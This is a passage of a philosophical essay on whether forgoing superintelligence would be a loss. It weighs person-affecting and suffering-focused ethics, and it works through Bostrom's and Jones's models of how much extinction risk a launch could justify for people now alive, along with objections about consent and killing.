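Bostrom acknowledged the non-identity problem in a note to his 2003 paper, where he wrote that choices with large effects on the future would typically replace one set of future people with another. On the person-affecting view he was considering, this gives no general moral reason to choose either set. The view therefore permits far more than leaving the galaxies empty. If a choice led to people on the plateau living to forty instead of eighty, it would not have been worse for them as long as their lives were worth living, because they would not otherwise have existed.

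Most people find this hard to accept in simpler cases. Parfit imagines that if a woman called Clare conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at forty, with no earlier symptoms. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Conceiving now is not worse for the first child, whose life would be well worth living, but most people think she should wait. In Parfit's larger example, a cheap energy policy increases global warming, and many people die in floods and droughts centuries later. Those people would never have existed without the policy.

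Parfit also objects to a weaker principle, under which being worse for people is only one way an outcome can be worse. The table shows how many years each of four people lives in three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | Never exists | Never exists |
| E | Never exists | 60 | 25 | Never exists |
| F | Never exists | Never exists | 30 | 10 |

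Kate is the only person who exists in both D and E, and she lives longer in E. Ruth is the only person who exists in both E and F, and she lives longer in F. On the weaker principle, therefore, D is in one way worse than E, E is in one way worse than F, and nothing counts in favour of D over E or E over F. But in D two people live for 120 years between them, and in F two people live for only forty. Parfit thinks the principle goes wrong because it leaves out everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes. In comparisons of distant futures, it would leave out nearly everyone.

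The philosopher David Boonin responds that such choices can make things go much worse but are not wrong, because they are worse for no one. He compares them to failing to give money that would save a distant child. If he is right, nobody has a duty to build superintelligence for the sake of future people, but the charge could still be true. Parfit replies that making things go much worse is wrong if an alternative would harm nobody and have no other moral flaw.

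Frick has a different solution, which he calls the Selection Requirement. If we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life would go better. Clare should therefore wait if she is going to have a child, though she has no reason to have one in the first place. This keeps the procreation asymmetry but gives up the narrow idea that an act can be wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone.

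The Selection Requirement also brings back part of the charge. People on a plateau would go on having children. If superintelligence would give the next generations much better lives, the requirement seems to favour a future that includes it, even though those generations would consist of different people. Frick states the requirement for a choice between two possible people, so applying it to whole populations of different sizes takes a further assumption. If it does apply, the loss depends on how much better future lives could be, not on how many more there could be. The loss is small if a good life on a plateau is already close to the best possible life.

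### A thousand years without children

Parfit opens his 2017 article with another case, in which we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the treatment makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the treatment, and human history ends after a thousand years. On the narrow principles, this outcome is not worse and nobody acted wrongly, because everyone got what they chose and nobody else exists. Parfit considers these principles "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. He thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

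The case is a serious problem for equivalence views, but like his example of the two wars, it does less to support the charge, because humanity dies out in the story, whereas it survives on a plateau.

Frick explains how someone can be horrified by the end of human history without wanting a larger population. He holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as people commonly think a language, a culture or a species is. We respond to that value by preserving humanity rather than by increasing its numbers. For instance, someone who wants the Aboriginal culture of Australia to survive need not want it to have as many members as possible. Frick mentions the human capacities for rational thought, moral sensitivity, art and science, and a sense of history, all of which humanity already has and would keep without superintelligence.

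The philosopher James Lenman argued that this position is unstable. He asked why it should matter how many generations of white rhinos there are if it doesn't matter how many there are at one time. Frick answers that Lenman treats value as something to maximise across time as well as space. We don't regret that there were no humans in the age of the dinosaurs, but it makes sense to want humanity to survive from now on. We can care about survival without wanting humanity to occupy as much of history as possible, just as a person can fear death without minding that they were not born five years earlier.

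On Frick's theory, therefore, the thousand-year choice destroys something of great value, but forgoing superintelligence need not. His reason to preserve humanity would also be a reason to build superintelligence if humanity were likely to die out sooner without it, but Bostrom makes that argument about survival separately.

### When existence counts as a benefit

Parfit rejects the narrow principles, but he still wants to explain morality in terms of what is good or bad for people. He proposes the Wide Principle, which holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. Someone who comes into existence and has a good life receives an "existential benefit". It would be worse if Clare conceived now, because that child would gain forty years of life and the child she could have later would gain eighty.

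Narveson argued that nobody can be better off as a result of being born. Parfit grants this but replies that a good life can still benefit the person who lives it, even if never existing would have been no worse for them. In his example, Sam will either endure fifty years of suffering or never exist. Never existing would not have been better for Sam, since there would have been no Sam. But most people who accept the asymmetry agree that this life would be bad for him. Parfit argues that if a bad life can harm the person who lives it without being worse for them than never existing, a good life can benefit them in the same way.

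This is a problem for anyone who explains the asymmetry by saying that existence can harm people but cannot benefit them. Frick avoids the problem because he accepts that a person can benefit by coming into existence, and denies only that we have a reason to provide this benefit. Parfit responds that people with good lives have reason to be grateful to those who created them. He allows that it may be more important to avoid giving people grounds for complaint than to give them grounds for gratitude, but he sees this as a difference of degree. They disagree about whether a benefit that nobody would miss can give us a reason to act.

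If existential benefits count, most of the loss from forgoing superintelligence can return. Theron Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, rejects the asymmetry and concludes that we have reason to settle planets throughout the galaxy and bring about trillions of happy lives. He thinks this reason is about as strong as the reason to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Some philosophers give existential benefits less weight than ordinary benefits, but the loss can still be very large. Even if each of 10⁵² possible lives counted for only a trillionth as much as an existing life, together they would count for as much as 10⁴⁰ existing lives.

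But this sum assumes that existential benefits add up, which the Wide Principle does not require. It implies only that an outcome with smaller benefits is "in one way" worse. Parfit hoped the principle would help him avoid the repugnant conclusion. He also thought it better for one man to live to eighty than for that man and another to live to forty each, though the total years lived are the same. He regarded the article as unfinished and died the day after submitting it.

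Parfit also thought it fairly plausible that we should sometimes give smaller benefits to existing people rather than larger benefits to merely possible people, even though this makes the outcome worse. He compared this to saving our own children instead of a greater number of strangers. He worried that if every generation acted this way, the quality of life might keep falling. His view gives someone who accepts the Wide Principle a way to defend forgoing superintelligence while admitting that it involves a loss.

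### The risk of miserable lives

Most of these cases assume that we know how good each life will be. In practice, any large population is likely to include some miserable people, and nobody can say in advance who they will be. Suppose that settling other planets would produce a trillion people, and that one in a million would have a life not worth living. On a simple version of the asymmetry, the million miserable lives count against settlement and the rest count for nothing. Forgoing settlement would then be better, even though almost everyone would have been happy.

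The same reasoning applies to ordinary parents. If a child has a 1% chance of a miserable life, that chance counts against having the child, but the 99% chance of a good life does not count in favour. Defenders of this view can avoid this problem by letting possible happiness cancel possible misery without giving a reason to create someone. But then the happiness of people who do not yet exist would matter, though only to offset misery.

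Frick wants to avoid the conclusion that people should stop having children, which David Benatar reaches by a different argument. He imagines a principle that permits procreation and asks who could reasonably reject it. The chance that any particular possible person will come into existence and be miserable is tiny, so that person's objection is weak. But a ban on having children would certainly impose a heavy burden on people who want to be parents.

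This defence works for ordinary families because living people have a strong interest in having children, but they have no comparable interest in populating distant galaxies with strangers. If Frick's test also applies to settling space, supporters of settlement need some other benefit to existing people to justify the risk of creating miserable lives. The technology used to settle space might provide that benefit if it also cured their diseases or protected them from disasters.

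On a narrow person-affecting view, people who are never created lose nothing, whether there would have been ten billion of them or 10⁵². But people alive today could still lose a great deal if humanity never builds superintelligence. Bostrom argued in 2003 that advanced technology might allow some of them to live for billions of subjective years. A totalist can accept a long wait, but someone concerned only with existing people has to weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills those people against the risk that they die of old age while waiting.

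## What people now alive would lose

Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, according to Bostrom. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, forgoing it might deprive people now alive of most of the life they could have had.

### Speed and safety

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that someone concerned only with existing people should want advanced technology to arrive quickly as well as safely. He argued for speed because breakthroughs might let some living people survive until humanity settles space. He thought we should give this at least a 1% chance, since technological forecasts have such a poor record. If those people then lived for a billion years, that 1% chance would be worth ten million years of life to each of them. This assumes that extra years keep their value. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better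 off than many people with far less money, but he thought that longer lives and greater mental powers might lose value more slowly than money does.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper relies on better medicine and leaves out uploaded minds, so its argument does not depend on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from an operation but will die fairly soon without it. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, which people can avoid by not playing.

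### The highest risk worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A launch either kills everyone immediately, with probability x, or succeeds. People alive today have about forty years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

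If a person's yearly risk of death stays at a constant rate m, their remaining life expectancy is 1/m. Let m0 be the rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Never launching gives each person q0/m0 quality-adjusted years on average. Launching gives (1 − x) · q1/m1. Launching therefore raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

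x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

If quality of life stays the same, someone who wanted only to maximise average lifespan would accept a risk of universal death of up to 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, for a successful launch that raised life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If success raised it only to 60 years, they would accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

These thresholds depend heavily on whether people value distant years as much as near ones. If they discount future years at a rate r, a life with annual mortality m is worth 1/(m + r) years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, forty years of expected life are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. We calculated the discounted figures in this table ourselves by applying Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years to the choice between launching now and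 never.

| Life expectancy after success | Quality of life after success | Threshold without discounting | Threshold at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years | Same as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 67% | 58% |

People may also care less about extra years once they expect many. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the simple model treats this as a fair bet. He therefore uses a utility function in which x years are worth x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where a larger γ means faster diminishing returns. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ of about 0.26. With that value, the threshold for 1,400 years is still 93% without discounting, by our calculation, but only 35% with a 3% discount rate.

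Even the lowest of these thresholds is high by ordinary safety standards. But the thresholds do not show that people alive today should want a launch now, since humanity may be able to wait and launch at lower risk.

### How long to wait

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p0 and decays at rate s, and nobody discounts future years, the best waiting time is

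t* = (1/s) · ln[p0 · (m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone today.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

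Waiting makes little sense when safety improves very slowly, because too many people die while the risk falls only slightly. A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly, and the longest delays make sense when it improves at a rate in between.

With a 5% yearly improvement, the best wait is 8.8 years, which gives people a life expectancy of about 774 years, compared with 700 if they launch immediately. If they waited fifty years, the risk would fall below 4%, but life expectancy would drop to about 414 years because most people now alive would have died by then. Discounting at 3% extends the best wait to about fifteen years. Making life after the launch twice as good shortens it again to about six.

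Bostrom also considers a version in which research speeds up once developers have a complete system to study. In many scenarios, the best plan is then to reach that stage quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should choose the launch date based on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

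In the basic timing model, never launching is best only if the starting risk is extremely high and safety improves little or not at all. For example, people with forty years left would do better never to launch if the risk stayed at 99% forever. If it stayed at 90%, they would do better to launch, as long as they did not discount future years or value extra years less.

These results make it hard to justify permanently forgoing superintelligence for the sake of existing people. But a delay that suits one generation may turn into a permanent ban even if nobody wants one, as Bostrom describes in a footnote. In his scenario, the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group is in charge and has its own reasons to wait, and each group grows old without the medicine it had hoped for.

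The non-identity problem does not remove this loss, because once later generations exist, continuing to forgo superintelligence can be worse for them.

### Priority for the worse off

The best time to launch differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. According to Bostrom, someone who gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore favour an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

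Bostrom considers whether we should favour the young because they have had less life so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at thirty, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to fifty. Bostrom thinks the 10-year-old does not have a stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time. The argument for haste would weaken considerably if a life were complete at about seventy, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup" and rejects.

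All of this assumes that the worse off would get the treatments. Bostrom sets aside who would gain most, though he mentions that citizens of the leading country might do better than others. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and nothing changed for the rest, the threshold for the average person would fall from 97% to 77%, or from 44% to 7% with discounting at 3%. For people who received nothing, any launch that might kill them would be bad. If the worse off were among them, giving priority to the worse off would favour delaying the launch, or at least guaranteeing access before anyone takes the risk.

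### Wealth and years of life

Bostrom's result comes mostly from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024, the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept if AI also makes them far richer. His answer depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

Jones also measures this with a parameter called γ, but his applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life. When Jones's γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's utility, so wealth can improve a life without limit. When it is 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, since people there value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

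In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With γ at 1, the best plan is to run the AI for forty years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan is not to use the AI at all, even with γ at 1.

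A second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking when AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
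|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model with γ at 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so no amount of consumption can make life more than about 17% better. Infinite wealth therefore justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does. The gain from living longer has no such limit, and Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so a person can weigh one chance of dying directly against another.

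*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern in another growth model. When γ is above 1, a social planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds this to the model, and code corrected in August 2025 shows that a pause is best in some cases.

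If extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable, they would lose little by forgoing the wealth superintelligence would bring. Poor people could lose much more, since extra consumption still helps them a great deal. But in Jones's model, if superintelligence also doubled lifespans, even comfortable people would lose enough by forgoing it to justify taking a risk of about one in four.

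Jones's planner also cares about people not yet born, so the model's results are not purely person-affecting. If the planner barely discounts the future, the acceptable risk in the case with infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

One objection to Bostrom's model starts from a footnote, where he explains that the risk x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence launches. His model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 97% of people. If 3% survive and live for 1,400 years each, average life expectancy is about 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now.

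Almost everyone would think it monstrous to kill nearly eight billion people so that about 240 million others could live for a very long time. For anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because survivors of the massacre could have children and preserve much of what people value. It is therefore hard to see why anyone who rejects the massacre should accept the gamble.

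Bostrom replies that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. He does not think this makes a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple model ignores diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. Even his more elaborate models do not support a policy on their own. He also thinks killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good. The massacre would also leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

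These replies protect Bostrom from the charge that he endorses the massacre, but they also limit what he can conclude from his numbers. In the earlier example with a 5% yearly improvement in safety, the best plan was to launch at a 32% risk. In the model, this is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity, so allowing time to wait reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the difference between killing people and letting technology progress matters as much as Bostrom suggests, a high life expectancy cannot settle whether people should launch.

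Jones acknowledges a similar problem at the end of his paper. An individual faces the same 10% chance of death whether a tenth of the population dies or humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, but many people think extinction is worse. He says this could justify more caution than his cutoffs do.

### Children and the world's continuing

Living people care about more than how long and how well they live. They may want their children to grow up safely, or humanity to survive after their own deaths. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom leaves out most of these preferences.

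Bostrom considers care for family members. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people already alive, and that the calculation leaves out his concern for future generations. Bostrom accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has put off. He thinks the person-affecting view may form part of a position more plausible than that view alone, but he does not present it as his own all-things-considered position.

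Häggström's objection is consistent with the person-affecting view. If someone alive today wants humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that desire. Whether this makes her worse off depends on the theory of welfare, but a person-affecting view can count it because she already exists.

Even a moderate preference of this kind makes a large difference to the timing. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to make humanity safer could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. This is still a delay, and to justify forgoing superintelligence for good, people would have to care much more about humanity's survival, or the risk would have to stop falling.

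Evidence is mixed on how strongly people care about future generations. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, but they spend far more on their current citizens. The online post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that the possibility of extinction does not mean AI needs a different framework from housing or medical policy. If we judge AI by the usual standards of policy, the interests of living people count for a great deal, but so do their wishes for their children and their country.

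Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If people in the Middle Ages had been offered a small chance of living for thousands of years and a large chance of extinction, accepting could have been the right choice under Bostrom's simple model. Had they accepted, probably none of us would be here. A defender of the narrow view can consistently answer that we would have lost nothing, since we would never have existed, but this will persuade few people who do not already hold the view.

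### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's first model assumes that without superintelligence people will keep dying at today's rate. Medicine might reduce that rate by other means, including AI systems that work only on biology. A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily prevent such progress.

If medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk from a launch would fall from 97% to 86%, or from 44% to 12% with a 3% discount rate. If medicine raised it to 1,400 years, a launch could no longer extend anyone's life, and only a better quality of life could justify the risk. A life twice as good would still justify a risk of up to 50%, if people value quality as the formula assumes.

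Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could make a long wait worthwhile. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring under current conditions. But he treats this as one scenario among others and does not estimate how likely it is. The whole loss from forgoing superintelligence depends on what would happen without it, so that probability is central to calculating the loss.

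Another possibility is cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom allows that current methods may preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles. He thinks a medical treatment for ageing would be easier to spread, though progress towards one has been slow. Cryonics also does little to reduce the loss from permanently forgoing superintelligence if reviving people would require it.

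### Risk without consent

A patient who needs heart surgery can refuse it, but a company or government that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who have said no. Launching it may be wrong even if doing so raises their life expectancy.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

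The gain in this case is trivial, so we can't learn much from it about a risk taken to gain centuries of life. If all the passengers instead had a fatal illness and the only hospital that could cure them were across the canal, they might well agree to the jump. But the driver would still have to ask them, and would wrong any passenger who refused and was taken anyway.

In his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which even he might find excessive. He proposes that developers should at least have informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to a thousand.

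Bostrom answers that an analysis of the gains and losses can inform a decision without settling who should make it. A doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the choice to the patient. Bostrom also expects the process that decides the outcome to fall short of the moral ideal, so he thinks it is useful to know which changes would benefit people.

This answers the complaint about the paper's silence but not the argument about consent. If people have a right to refuse a deadly risk, a favourable average does not cancel that right. But a ban also affects people who have not agreed to it. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk cannot take it on her own, because a launch exposes everyone else too. Opponents of a launch have to argue that imposing a new risk of death is worse than withholding a possible cure. Many people accept this distinction in medicine, where a surgeon may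 not kill one patient to save several others.

The argument from consent concerns what people may do, so it does not show that people would lose little by forgoing superintelligence. A launch could be wrong because most people oppose it, even though a successful one would give them much longer lives. If a solid majority agreed to the risk, Häggström's minimum condition would no longer rule out a launch.

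### What would make forgoing cheap

How much people now alive would lose by forgoing superintelligence depends on the alternative. Compared with a successful launch on Bostrom's assumptions, they would lose an average of 1,360 years of life each. For eight billion people, this comes to about 10¹³ years, an immense loss but tiny compared with Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives. Compared with a launch that is very likely to kill everyone, they may lose nothing, or even benefit.

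To conclude that even a successful launch would give existing people little, someone with a person-affecting view has to add at least one of these premises:

- **Limited medical benefits:** Superintelligence would arrive too late for most people now alive, would not slow ageing much, or would help only a few of them.
- **Another source of the benefits:** Ordinary medicine and narrower AI would provide most of the extra years anyway.
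- **Little value in the gains:** Much longer or richer lives would be only slightly better for the people who live them.

These premises can reinforce one another. Suppose superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 60 years, but other medicine would raise it to 55 without any risk. With a 3% discount rate and unchanged quality of life, launching superintelligence would justify at most a 3% chance of everyone dying.

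Someone who rejects all three can still hold that living people would lose little by forgoing superintelligence, compared with a real launch, if the risk from launching is high enough and will not fall, or if they care enough about humanity's survival. But if waiting would make a launch much safer, these considerations support a long pause, and people alive later would have to decide whether to continue it.

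## Views that put the prevention of suffering first

In Bostrom's calculations for people now alive, the long lives of some can make up for the deaths of others. On the total view, enough happy people can make up for any number of miserable ones. People who hold suffering-focused views reject this trade-off or require far more happiness to outweigh each unit of suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) uses the term for all ethical views that give special priority to reducing suffering. He defines suffering as a state of mind that feels bad overall, so an aching leg on an enjoyable walk does not count. Someone who puts suffering first can also believe in rights or duties, and Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to the subject includes such views.

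### How the views differ

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal" and that there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. R. N. Smart later named this idea negative utilitarianism. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) defines its strong form as the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would result in less total suffering. Weak negative utilitarians also count happiness, but give suffering more weight.

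In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that Popper never held the strong view and that few people do. H. B. Acton, who defended the weak view, thought it could be more urgent to make a happy man happier than to relieve suffering that another person had brought on himself.

On threshold views, happiness can make up for ordinary pains but not for suffering beyond a certain severity. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines one such view in *The weight of suffering*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the view is that a life can contain so much suffering that no amount of well-being in other people's lives can counterbalance it. Mogensen derives this view from a few plausible premises and then looks for ways to reject it.

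Other philosophers deny that happiness has any value beyond the absence of something bad. Lukas Gloor, who calls his version tranquilism, holds that a state of consciousness is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change, so quiet contentment is as good as ecstasy, and neither is better than not existing. He applies this only to the value of experiences and leaves room for other goods, such as achievement. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism concerns preferences instead. In his view, we do no good by creating a desire and satisfying it, but we do harm if we leave it frustrated. Teo Ajantaival calls theories like these "minimalist axiologies" because they rank outcomes only by how little of what is bad they contain.

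Vinding also describes an intermediate position, which he attributes to David Pearce and Clark Wolf. On this view, some happy states are better than others, but no improvement above a neutral state is worth as much as an improvement below it.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar argues, more radically, that coming into existence always harms the person who does so. He compares a person's existence with that person never existing.

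| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Existence therefore has a disadvantage compared with non-existence, and its pleasures do not count as an advantage. It would have been better not to start even a wonderful life that included a single headache. This does not mean that people should end their lives, because Benatar thinks death is itself very bad and that ending a life needs a much stronger justification than not starting one.

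The weak point in Benatar's argument is the claim that an absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good. If that makes sense, it is hard to see why an absence of pleasure could not be bad when there is nobody for whom it is bad. If neither makes sense, non-existence has no advantage. Benatar's table fits the procreation asymmetry, but Frick's account of conditional reasons also explains it, without implying that every birth is a harm.

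Benatar's argument implies that humanity loses nothing if 10⁵² people never live across the universe, but it also implies that the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth would be better off unborn. People who want to forgo superintelligence because a long human history would be good therefore cannot rely on it.

### The case for giving suffering more weight

Surgeons give patients anaesthesia to spare them agony. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Jamie Mayerfeld compares this with giving people a harmless drug that produces a joy as intense as that agony. He thinks it would clearly be less important to provide the joy. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, uses the case to argue against the idea that suffering and happiness matter equally.

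Vinding's central case is a broadcast in which torturers torment one person for the pleasure of billions of viewers. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, the broadcast is right as long as the audience is large enough and enjoys it enough. According to Mathison, Mayerfeld also rejects this conclusion, holding that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one".

We might be reacting to the audience's cruelty, or to the use of a person as a means. Vinding tries to control for this by changing only the purpose of the torture, which now prevents even worse torture of many other people. Many people who condemn the broadcast would find this version at least easier to defend, although it also uses the victim as a means. He concludes that the difference lies in what the torture achieves. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't prove that no amount of happiness could justify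 the torture, because judging the broadcast requires us to imagine the combined pleasure of billions of people, which nobody can do well.

Vinding also appeals to Parfit's principle that benefits to a person who is already well off cannot compensate someone else for a burden. Utilitarians can accept this, because they claim only that the outcome is better overall, not that the viewers' enjoyment compensates the victim. Mayerfeld is more confident that his asymmetry holds between different people than within a single life.

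Trade-offs within one life at least avoid the problem of using one person for the benefit of others. Vinding asks how much of the worst possible suffering we would endure to have ten years of the greatest bliss instead of ten years of feeling neutral. Many people would refuse any amount. He thinks those who accept a full day are among the most willing, and even they want 3,650 days of bliss for one day of suffering. The Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst torture followed by forty years of bliss. Those who choose the torture get about 2,100 days of bliss for each day of it.

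These are guesses about what people would choose, and fear of the torture may distort the choice. Vinding replies that people undergoing extreme suffering know the most about it, and that they often judge that nothing could make up for it. But someone in agony is well placed to judge how bad the agony is, not how good forty years of bliss would be. If we trust the victim's judgment during the torture, we need a reason not to trust the same person's judgment twenty years later.

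Gloor and Adriano Mannino imagine a case closer to the choice about superintelligence, in which we can fly to only one of two planets. On one, a thousand people live in misery, and we could give them the means to live happily. The other is empty, and we could create a million happy people there. Many people would help the thousand, but they might still think it a pity that the second planet stays empty.

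Mathison distinguishes the claim that we have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to create happiness from the claim that suffering makes the world worse by more than equally intense happiness makes it better. Only the second claim, which is about value, can answer the curtailed-potential charge. Popper's remark about a "moral appeal" is a claim about duty, so someone could accept it and still agree with Bostrom that an unsettled universe is an enormous loss.

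### When a vast future turns negative

A simple formula shows how the value of a future depends on the weight we give to suffering. Let H be the amount of happiness in it, S the amount of suffering, measured on the same scale of intensity, and w the weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness. The value of the future is

V = H − wS.

If a fraction p of all experience is suffering and the rest is equally intense happiness, V is negative whenever

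w > (1 − p)/p.

A future that is 99.9% happiness and 0.1% suffering is therefore bad overall if w is greater than 999. The table gives the threshold for other fractions.

| Share of suffering | The future is bad overall if w exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One part in a million | 999,999 |
| One part in a hundred million | 99,999,999 |

The condition does not depend on the size of the population, but the total value is proportional to it. Take Bostrom's 10⁵² lives and suppose that one in a thousand consists of suffering. If w is 998, this future is worth as much as 10⁴⁹ happy lives. If w is 1,000, it is as bad as 10⁴⁹ happy lives would be good. Both figures are far larger than anything that could happen on Earth in a billion years. Giving suffering more weight therefore makes the loss from forgoing superintelligence small only in the rare case where happiness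 and weighted suffering almost exactly cancel. Otherwise, the loss remains astronomical or becomes an astronomical gain.

At Vinding's rate of 3,650 to one, any future in which suffering makes up more than about 0.03% of experience would be bad overall. But his book also describes a population of 10³² in which only one person in a hundred million lives in extreme suffering. At that rate, the suffering would cancel less than one ten-thousandth of the happiness. There would still be 10²⁴ victims, more than a hundred trillion times the number of people alive today, and Vinding doubts that anything could justify creating so much misery. To call this future bad overall, he needs a rate above 99,999,999 to one or the stronger claim that happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering at all.

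On that stronger claim, no finite w is high enough, and adding one life of torture to a universe of happy people makes it worse than an empty universe. Suppose happiness can outweigh pain only below some threshold. Wherever the threshold lies, one person could suffer slightly above it while a trillion others suffer slightly below it. If we could help only the one or the trillion, a strict threshold view seems to favour the one, although that person's pain is barely worse than each of the others'. Extending the priority to all suffering avoids this problem, but then no amount of joy can make up for a stubbed toe.

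The formula also assumes that we can tell when happiness and suffering are equally intense. Mathison argues that no human pleasure is as intense as the pain of torture. If so, suffering could outweigh happiness in the sum even when w is 1, because an hour of torture would contain more suffering than an hour of the greatest human pleasure would contain happiness. He limits this claim to humans and allows that other creatures might differ, so redesigned minds might feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

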